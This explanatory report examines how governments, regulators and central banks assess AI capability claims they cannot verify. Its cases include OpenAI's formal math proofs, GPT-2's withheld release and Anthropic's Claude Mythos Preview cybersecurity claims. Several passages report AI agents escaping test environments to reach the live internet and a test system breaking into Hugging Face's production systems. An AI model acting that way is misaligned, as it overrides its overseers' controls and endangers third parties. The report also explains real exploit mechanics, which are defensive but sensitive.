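# How institutions react to AI capability announcements they cannot verify

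## What a capability claim is and who has to act on it

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A capability claim is a public statement by one of these labs about what a new model can do or how dangerous that ability is. For example, a lab may say that its model can prove theorems, write software for a day without help, or find security holes in computer systems. Labs sometimes make these claims while the model is still being trained. Governments, central banks and regulators often hear of a claim when everyone else does, and may have to decide how to respond before anyone outside the company has tested the model.

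Many claims appear in a system card, the report a company publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. In the 2025 card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI gave scores for how well each model resisted "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules) and how often each made up facts when answering a set of four thousand questions. OpenAI picked those tests, ran them and wrote up the results. In an independent evaluation, a body other than the developer designs and runs the test.

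A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet. Such flaws were central to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its model Claude Mythos Preview. They are awkward to use as evidence because a company that published an unfixed flaw to prove its point would also reveal it to attackers.

### What an outsider would need in order to check

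For some claims the published output is enough. Others require use of the model, and others again require a look inside the company.

Mathematics provides the clearest example of a checkable output. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems, all from a model the company had not yet released. It was accompanied by proofs in Lean, a programming language in which the author writes every step of a proof as code and a small program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the whole proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the release comprised a 249-page manuscript and openly licensed Lean files with a count of zero for "sorry", the word used in Lean to skip a step. Checking the proofs this way does not require trusting OpenAI or its model. Some human work remains, though it does not require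 OpenAI's permission. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

Ordinary written proofs can be checked in the same way, but more slowly. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts the same day, according to the public revision history cited in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The model behind the papers stayed private throughout (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026), but anyone could still check the proofs for mistakes.

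A success rate is harder to verify because a single solution cannot confirm it. If a company reports that its model solves 70% of the problems in a test, somebody has to give the same model the same problems under comparable conditions and count how many it solves. Any competent group can try this with a publicly available model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, does so regularly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, is based on tests of public models. Outsiders who want to test a model that isn't publicly available depend on the developer for access.

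Other claims are about what goes on inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. (An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps with little supervision.) According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

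To check the 46%, an outsider would need the list of tasks, the estimates of how long each would take a person, and the rule for deciding what counted as done. Buying access to OpenAI's models would not help much, because the number describes work that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed between March and October, which could have a large effect on the rate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and never improve. The overall rate would be about 30% if researchers delegated one monitoring task for every nine serving-code tasks, and 52% if they delegated equal numbers of each. (These proportions are invented; the actual mix is not public.) Better models probably account for some of the actual rise too, but the headline figures don't show how much.

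Several other numbers in the same report measure spending and activity, which are even less direct evidence of ability. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, and average agent running time had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI observed that the running time is little evidence of the quality of the agents' output.

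METR has had something close to the necessary access at a rival company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and much other internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times its historical pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. So the access affected how METR read the risk report. The public still can't check much of METR's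 assessment and has to take its word, though that is better than taking Anthropic's.

### One announcement, several claims

Companies do not sort their statements this way when they publish. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), posted on September 8, is an example. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI proved that they can, for a fluid under a smooth outside force, and released a written proof and a Lean version. Anyone can check that part of the announcement. Scientific American said the Lean certification all but guaranteed correctness.

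In the same post, OpenAI says the model behind the proof is "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", then the company's newest named model. Outsiders could not test this because they did not have access to the model. OpenAI also says that about 10,000 agents worked at once and reached a solution 88 hours after launch, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. Only OpenAI's internal records could confirm those figures. The correctness of the proof also has no bearing on the most bitter dispute over the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denied seeing their work but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

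OpenAI first announced its Navier-Stokes result on a press call, before any outsider had seen the proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published text narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not. An official who had to react on the day of the call would have been reacting to a broader claim than the one OpenAI later published.

Even a perfect proof doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI set its agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, a few other important problems and a set of easier ones. It reported solving Navier–Stokes and a related question about fluids without viscosity, and it moved agents off the other Millennium problems once Navier–Stokes looked the most promising. More than half of the roughly 300 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write) went on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's post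 doesn't yield a success rate, because it would be unfair to count the abandoned attempts as failures and wrong to ignore them. The August release has the same gap. OpenAI called it "a selection of ten results", and the Lean files would be identical whether the company had attempted twelve problems or a thousand. On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison remarked on his blog that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had paid to attempt without reaching a solution (Willison, 2026).

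Developers can make a capability claim easier to check by reporting results on a complete set of problems that someone else chose. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge written by outside mathematicians, and shared the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Readers can therefore count the failures as well as the successes.

How much a missing success rate matters depends on the decision. A company thinking of replacing staff with AI agents needs to know how often the agents fail. For a bank worried about intruders, one working attack may be enough to do harm. In that case, a single verified output is strong evidence, though the bank would still want to know how much the attack cost to find.

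### GPT-2 and the first withheld model

Outsiders faced a version of this problem in 2019 with a far weaker system, GPT-2. It was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI announced it on February 14 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), releasing a much smaller version and a technical paper but withholding the full model, its dataset and its training code. The company said it did so because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news stories, impersonations and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to give the field time for discussion.

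The announcement included samples of GPT-2's writing that OpenAI said it had chosen by hand. OpenAI also reported that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics and could do poorly on technical ones. Readers could judge the samples but had no way to test the reported rate on the full model.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, in May and August, and the complete model in November. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that withholding the model had annoyed many researchers, and that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modeling had rebuilt it anyway. University partners with early access tested OpenAI's warning. A Cornell team found that readers gave the full model's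 text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. A center on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate extremist propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

The lack of observed misuse over nine months is weak evidence that GPT-2 was a false alarm, though people have cited it as one ever since. A harmless model would have produced the same result, but so would a moderately harmful one that few people had yet used. The episode does show that outsiders could check the claim by rebuilding the model, at a cost two students could manage. Outsiders cannot do this for a frontier model in 2026. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the 2019 post,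 later helped found Anthropic.

### Who receives the claims

The public bodies that have to respond differ in their powers, and even more in what they can find out for themselves.

| Body | What it can do about a claim | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Government executives | Issue orders, set purchasing rules, summon company leaders | Little, without a testing institute to ask |
| Legislatures | Take testimony, pass laws, fund testing | What witnesses and documents reveal |
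| Testing institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the US body CAISI | Test models and advise the rest of government | The model, where the developer grants access |
| Financial supervisors | Question banks about their defenses and require repairs | The banks' readiness, but not the model |
| Central banks | Warn the public, run stress tests, lend in a crisis | Effects on markets and payments |
| Securities regulators | Enforce disclosure rules, penalize statements that mislead investors | Company records, through an investigation |
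| Courts | Order disclosure, award damages, forbid conduct | Company records, once somebody sues |

The bodies that can compel a company to hand over its records tend to get involved late. Those that may have to act within days, such as a financial supervisor unsure whether banks' software is safe, mostly have no power over the AI company.

Legislatures hear capability claims as testimony. OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media in 2019, while it was still withholding the full GPT-2. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google testified under oath at a New York City Council hearing on October 5, 2026, that its agents had escaped test environments three times and reached the live internet. An oath makes a false statement riskier but does not verify the testimony. The council was also considering a bill to ban deploying AI models without outside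 certification. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 escapes by the company's agents, and asked the court to require safeguards.

### Whether checking can keep up

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal testing effort at the standards agency NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, thinks these bodies are falling further behind. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls the problem "verification asymmetry", meaning that capabilities are growing quickly and the capacity to check them is not. His main example is an incident that summer in which a system using OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face found the break-in and shut it down on its own, and OpenAI took another five days to realize that its own test was the source. Taylor treats mathematics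 as an exception because anyone can download a Lean proof and verify it in minutes, while engineering, biotechnology and defense have nothing comparable.

Taylor compares current practice to testing a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line. Chipmakers measure at each step, so they learn which step failed while they can still act on it. By Taylor's own account, the NIST effort went wrong because its evaluators needed to work inside and alongside the labs but had neither the money nor the access. Taylor wants Congress to pay now for teams that work this way, and wants CAISI to publish a set of evaluations alongside its classified ones. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy any system that lacked evidence of what had been checked, how, and with what uncertainty. NIST has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995. Taylor rejects a proposal by Demis Hassabis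 of DeepMind for a standards body funded by the labs, because it would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Under that proposal, labs would volunteer models to the body up to thirty days before release.

One worry is that public tests show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that the ciphers protecting federal systems are also public, and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison seems weaker than Taylor allows, because publishing a cipher does not change it, but a developer can train a model on a published test and raise the model's score without improving its ability. Publishing the methods but withholding some questions might prevent this.

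Taylor supports the central claim with telling incidents but does not measure checking capacity over time. Kinniment and colleagues, writing as evaluators, also support it, adding in the full title of their update that the capabilities they track "are getting harder to measure". The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against it, at least in mathematics, because an AI model did the formal checking in 17 hours. Where a machine can check the answer, better models may also improve checking. Most of what supervisors and governments need to know about a model is not yet in a form that a machine can check.

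## What Anthropic said about Claude Mythos Preview and what outsiders could confirm

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to make generally available because of the model's skill at attacking software. Anthropic made its main claims on a launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, gave the technical details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They distinguish a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) from an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw).

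Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic said it would be irresponsible to describe them. It promised to reveal them later and published cryptographic hashes of some of its files so that outsiders could eventually check that it had those files in April.

| Claim on April 7 | What outsiders could inspect | What Anthropic held back |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities | A summary of how contractors rated 198 reports | Nearly all the reports |
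| Flaws in every major operating system and web browser | Fixed flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux | The browser exploits, and exploits for most other operating systems |
| A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD | The code, the fix and a full explanation | Little of importance |
| 181 working Firefox exploits, against 2 for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 | The totals and a short account of the test | The exact number of attempts |
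| Access for the launch partners and over 40 other organizations | The names of eleven partners | The names of the others |

Anthropic worded the second claim in two ways on the same page. It wrote in one sentence that the thousands of flaws include "some in every major operating system and web browser", and in another that the thousands are "in" all of them. The first wording is safer to rely on because it would be true even if each system and browser had only a few serious flaws and most of the rest were in obscure software.

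Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the first partners, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. It later said it had about 50 partners. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the program then added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. In October Anthropic moved the members into a wider scheme with three levels of access for security professionals.

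### The bugs anyone could read

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many firewalls run it. The 27-year-old bug was in its code for TCP, the protocol that numbers the bytes computers send each other and tracks which ones arrive. Since 1998 OpenBSD has let a receiver report that it has, for example, bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start.

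Mythos Preview found that one malicious report could make the code delete the only hole in the list and then try to attach a new hole to the missing one, which crashes the machine. This should be impossible, because the reported range would have to start both at or below the start of the hole and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. But OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the 32-bit result. If an attacker picks a start about two billion bytes (2^31) away from the real data, the subtraction overflows and both conditions test as true.

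A programmer can follow all of this in the published code. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, the person who added the feature in November 1998 took responsibility for the bug. The bug lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, but not take it over. Carlini and colleagues said the run that found the bug cost under $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would succeed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

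A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was more dangerous. It let an attacker anywhere on the internet take complete control of a server that shares files over a protocol called NFS. The code copied up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with room for 96, and the excess could overwrite the data that determines which instruction the processor runs next. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the attack with no human help after the initial request. The attack was too long for one packet, so the model split it across six. FreeBSD published an advisory on March 26, before the announcement. AISLE, a startup with a rival system for finding flaws, counts it among three FreeBSD advisories credited to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Outsiders can therefore confirm the flaw, but they have only Anthropic's word that nobody helped the model.

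Carlini and colleagues also reported some failures. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. It did write nearly a dozen attacks that combine several flaws to give an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it. Carlini and colleagues also thought that the oldest flaw they described in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, would be hard to turn into a working attack.

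### Whether finding them took Mythos

These bugs are real, but a weaker model might have found them too. Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE gave the flawed FreeBSD function to eight small or cheap models. He reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight spotted the overflow, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD bug was harder. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of errors and proposed essentially the right fix, but Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, labeled the OpenBSD code robust.

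Fort gave the models the right function and some context about what it did, so they did not have to search for it, whereas Mythos Preview had scanned hundreds of files. Fort said the experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the prompts hinted at what kinds of bug to look for.

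Another problem with the perfect score was that a model that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this, Fort ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Fort took this as support for AISLE's view that the system around a model matters more than the model, though AISLE has a commercial interest in that view because it sells such a system.

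AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, answered part of the criticism by describing a scanner that works through an entire codebase without anyone picking out the relevant function. The scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model. AISLE knew the flaw was there, but it also reported new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers had confirmed. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a second company, Vidoc, found that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in three runs out of three, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time. It therefore seems likely that models available before April could have found at least some of the bugs Anthropic chose to show off.

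The results on curl, a library for transferring data, support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and returned four false positives, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found more or subtler problems than the earlier tools. However, curl is only one project, and an unusually well-inspected one.

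XBOW, a security company with early access, compared the models more directly. On its tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But XBOW also found that giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. After the launch, the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. XBOW's finding makes this rise hard to interpret, because either a better model or $100 million of free computing could have caused it.

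### Turning flaws into attacks

Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic then had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to write exploits for them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29.

The 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of separate ways into Firefox. Anthropic did not publish the exact number of attempts, so outsiders could not work out a success rate. It would be 72% with 250 attempts and 36% with 500. According to a footnote, the target was a test program imitating part of Firefox, without the sandbox that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. On a real user's machine, an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to get out of the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues said that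 Mythos Preview had also written complete browser attacks that escape the sandbox, but these were among the exploits Anthropic withheld.

Better evidence came in May, when *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two new benchmarks from university researchers. ExploitBench has 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with V8's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code within the V8 process on 21 of them. No other model did so on any flaw under the standard setup, though one did on two flaws with its developer's own tooling. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from a wider range of software. With two hours per flaw and the main defenses off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

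Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks, so the evaluation was not fully independent, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts. Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 is about tenfold on ExploitGym and about ninetyfold on the Firefox test. Such ratios depend heavily on how close to zero the older model scored, but the tests consistently show that Opus 4.6 could rarely write a working exploit and Mythos Preview often could.

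Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that there was a clear jump in writing exploits but not in finding flaws. That seems right, and it means the better-supported part of Anthropic's claim is also the more alarming one, because attackers need exploits.

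### What AISI found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview before most people had heard of it. In April it published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. They were the strongest outside evidence in the first weeks because the evaluation was independent.

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", inside a system with a security flaw, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Success is easy to score, but each task tests only a narrow skill. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

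A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which the model has to carry out a whole attack, with each step depending on earlier ones. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over entirely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected higher scores with more tokens.

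Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to measure precisely how often it succeeds. By the usual 95% standard, AISI's result of three successes in ten attempts is compatible with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, about one in forty sets of ten attempts would produce three or more successes, and three or fewer would be about as rare if the rate were 65%.

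The range was also easier than most real targets. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the control systems of an industrial plant. It got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

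In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A result of 6 out of 10 is consistent with any true success rate from 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the range for the April result. If the April and May versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The new success on Cooling Tower and AISI's judgment that the later version was stronger make a real improvement more likely than the results on The Last Ones do alone.

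Epoch AI and The Decoder reported that Glasswing partners had the stronger version. Officials who relied on AISI's April report were therefore reading about a weaker model than the one already in use. AISI could tell that Mythos Preview was ahead of the previous trend, but its narrower tests were too short to show how far. The model completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens.

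### The sample behind "thousands"

On April 7 Anthropic had thousands of reports that its model had rated high or critical in severity, and expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those 198 and were within one level in 98%. Given the sample size, the 95% confidence interval for exact agreement is about 85% to 93%.

That interval applies to the other reports only if the 198 were a random sample of them, and they probably were not. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers. Severity may be easiest to agree on for the bugs that look most serious. Anthropic hedged the extrapolation by saying it would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities, and thousands more high-severity ones, if the results held for the other reports.

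The 89% figure is also about severity, and a model can rate real flaws accurately while reporting many that do not exist. On April 17, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had not said how often the model wrongly flagged sound code, and they called the published examples "a highlight reel". If false alarms were common, skilled people would still have to do much of the work. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but wanted independent audits and published performance figures.

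Anthropic had a good way to confirm memory bugs, which made up most of its examples. These bugs make a program read or write memory it should not touch, and a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects this when the program runs. If the model's attack triggers the detector, the bug is real. Carlini and colleagues said this was why they had had no false positives on FFmpeg. They conceded that no such check exists for logic bugs, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in.

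Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 states that Claude Mythos Preview had by then scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity.

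About one report in ten was a false alarm. That rate is low, but it probably covers only reports that had already passed a filter. In the process Anthropic described in April, a second copy of the model reviews each report and discards the weak ones. Schneier and Lie had asked for the rate before any filtering.

Claude's severity ratings look less accurate than they did in April. Reviewers found that 28% of the 1,752 reports described real bugs but lowered their severity to medium or low. If exact agreement had stayed at 89%, no more than 11% could have moved. The 198 evidently did not represent the later reports, as one would expect given the selection of the most severe bugs. Maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software, disagreed with Claude even more. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck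 examined Anthropic's public records about five months after the launch. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

The word "thousands" is still reasonably well supported. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by the 62.4% and estimated nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in open-source code alone. This is another extrapolation from a sample that may not be random. But even if the unchecked reports were only half as likely as the checked ones to describe serious vulnerabilities, the total would be about 2,500. Anthropic also said that its partners had found over ten thousand more in their own software, most of which outsiders had no way to check.

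Schneier and Lie also expected the model, when used alone, to do worse on software unlike anything in its training data. Browser and Linux code is widely available online, but most code in medical devices, industrial controllers and regional banks is not. They worried that an attacker who knew such a system well could compensate for that weakness. AISI's May result on Cooling Tower suggests that the model could attack industrial systems, but Cooling Tower is a simulation with no defenders, and little of the other public evidence concerns specialized software.

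### The dispute over 271 Firefox fixes

Mozilla announced in April that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). But the public record for Firefox 150 seemed to show far fewer than 271. Software makers list vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue under CVE numbers, and the developer blog post *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs* noted that Mozilla explicitly credited only three CVEs to the model.

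Both numbers can be right, because Mozilla bundles bugs it finds internally under shared CVE numbers. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* traced the AI-assisted findings to three bundles of 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total, 316, is higher than 271, presumably because other models or people found some of the bugs. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Counting CVE numbers would therefore badly understate the model's findings, though outsiders still have to rely on Mozilla for how many of the bundled bugs the model found.

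The gap between 271 and 22 reflects more than the difference between the two models. Mozilla also built software that let the model run its own tests and discard anything it could not reproduce, and it considered this software central to the results. The count of 22 also apparently leaves out most of the bugs Opus 4.6 found, because they were not security problems by Mozilla's standard. Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 bugs from that model, all of them real.

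Mozilla's testimony is still valuable. It worked with Anthropic and is not a neutral judge, but it knows its own code and has to deal with false reports. Mozilla wrote in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that only months earlier, AI-written bug reports had been known mostly as "unwanted slop". According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. But a small team could now find more bugs in a few weeks than before.

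### What maintainers had fixed by November

Mozilla fixed its bugs quickly because it was working on its own product. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, were much slower. On May 22 Anthropic's new public dashboard showed that 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects had been patched (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). Maintainers had patched 75 of the about 530 rated high or critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier called this "weird" and said Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

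Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first of these has weakened over time. When Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on November 2, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of 629 patches, or 12%. By then, every report in the May count was over five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of them would have had no known fix. Overwork and silent fixes may explain much of the gap. Another likely cause is that many of the bugs mattered little to maintainers. Of the 1,596 early reports, 1,129 had gone to maintainers without human review, and the model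 had rated only 175 of those high or critical.

The low patch rate is therefore poor evidence that the bugs were fake. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The figures also combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models, so they cannot show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

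Garrity found other reasons to treat the totals with caution. At the time of that check, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the underlying ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. In 18 cases, maintainers had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it to them. Garrity still considered AI tools very useful for finding vulnerabilities, and objected mainly that the published numbers were inconsistent.

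The individual entries are easier to check than the totals. By November the dashboard listed flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, nginx and LibreOffice, with public records. One critical flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website.

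## How central banks and financial supervisors responded to Mythos

On Tuesday, April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, one of the first banks to get the model, could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, which helps explain how Bessent and Powell gathered them so fast.

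Bessent and Powell probably knew more than the public did. Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before the release, according to a Reuters source quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). But the briefing was the developer's own account, and AISI did not publish its tests until April 13. The administration had no obvious reason to promote Anthropic, since the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence signaled a worry about the whole financial system, separate from that dispute.

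Anthropic's published examples did not include a flaw in a bank's own systems. Bloomberg pointed out that the closest was a browser attack that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as one run by the victim's bank.

### The first six weeks

Other authorities followed within days. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met with bank executives on April 10. By April 12 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the UK Treasury were in talks with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). They also raised the subject in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an existing forum where the Bank of England and financial firms plan for disruptions.

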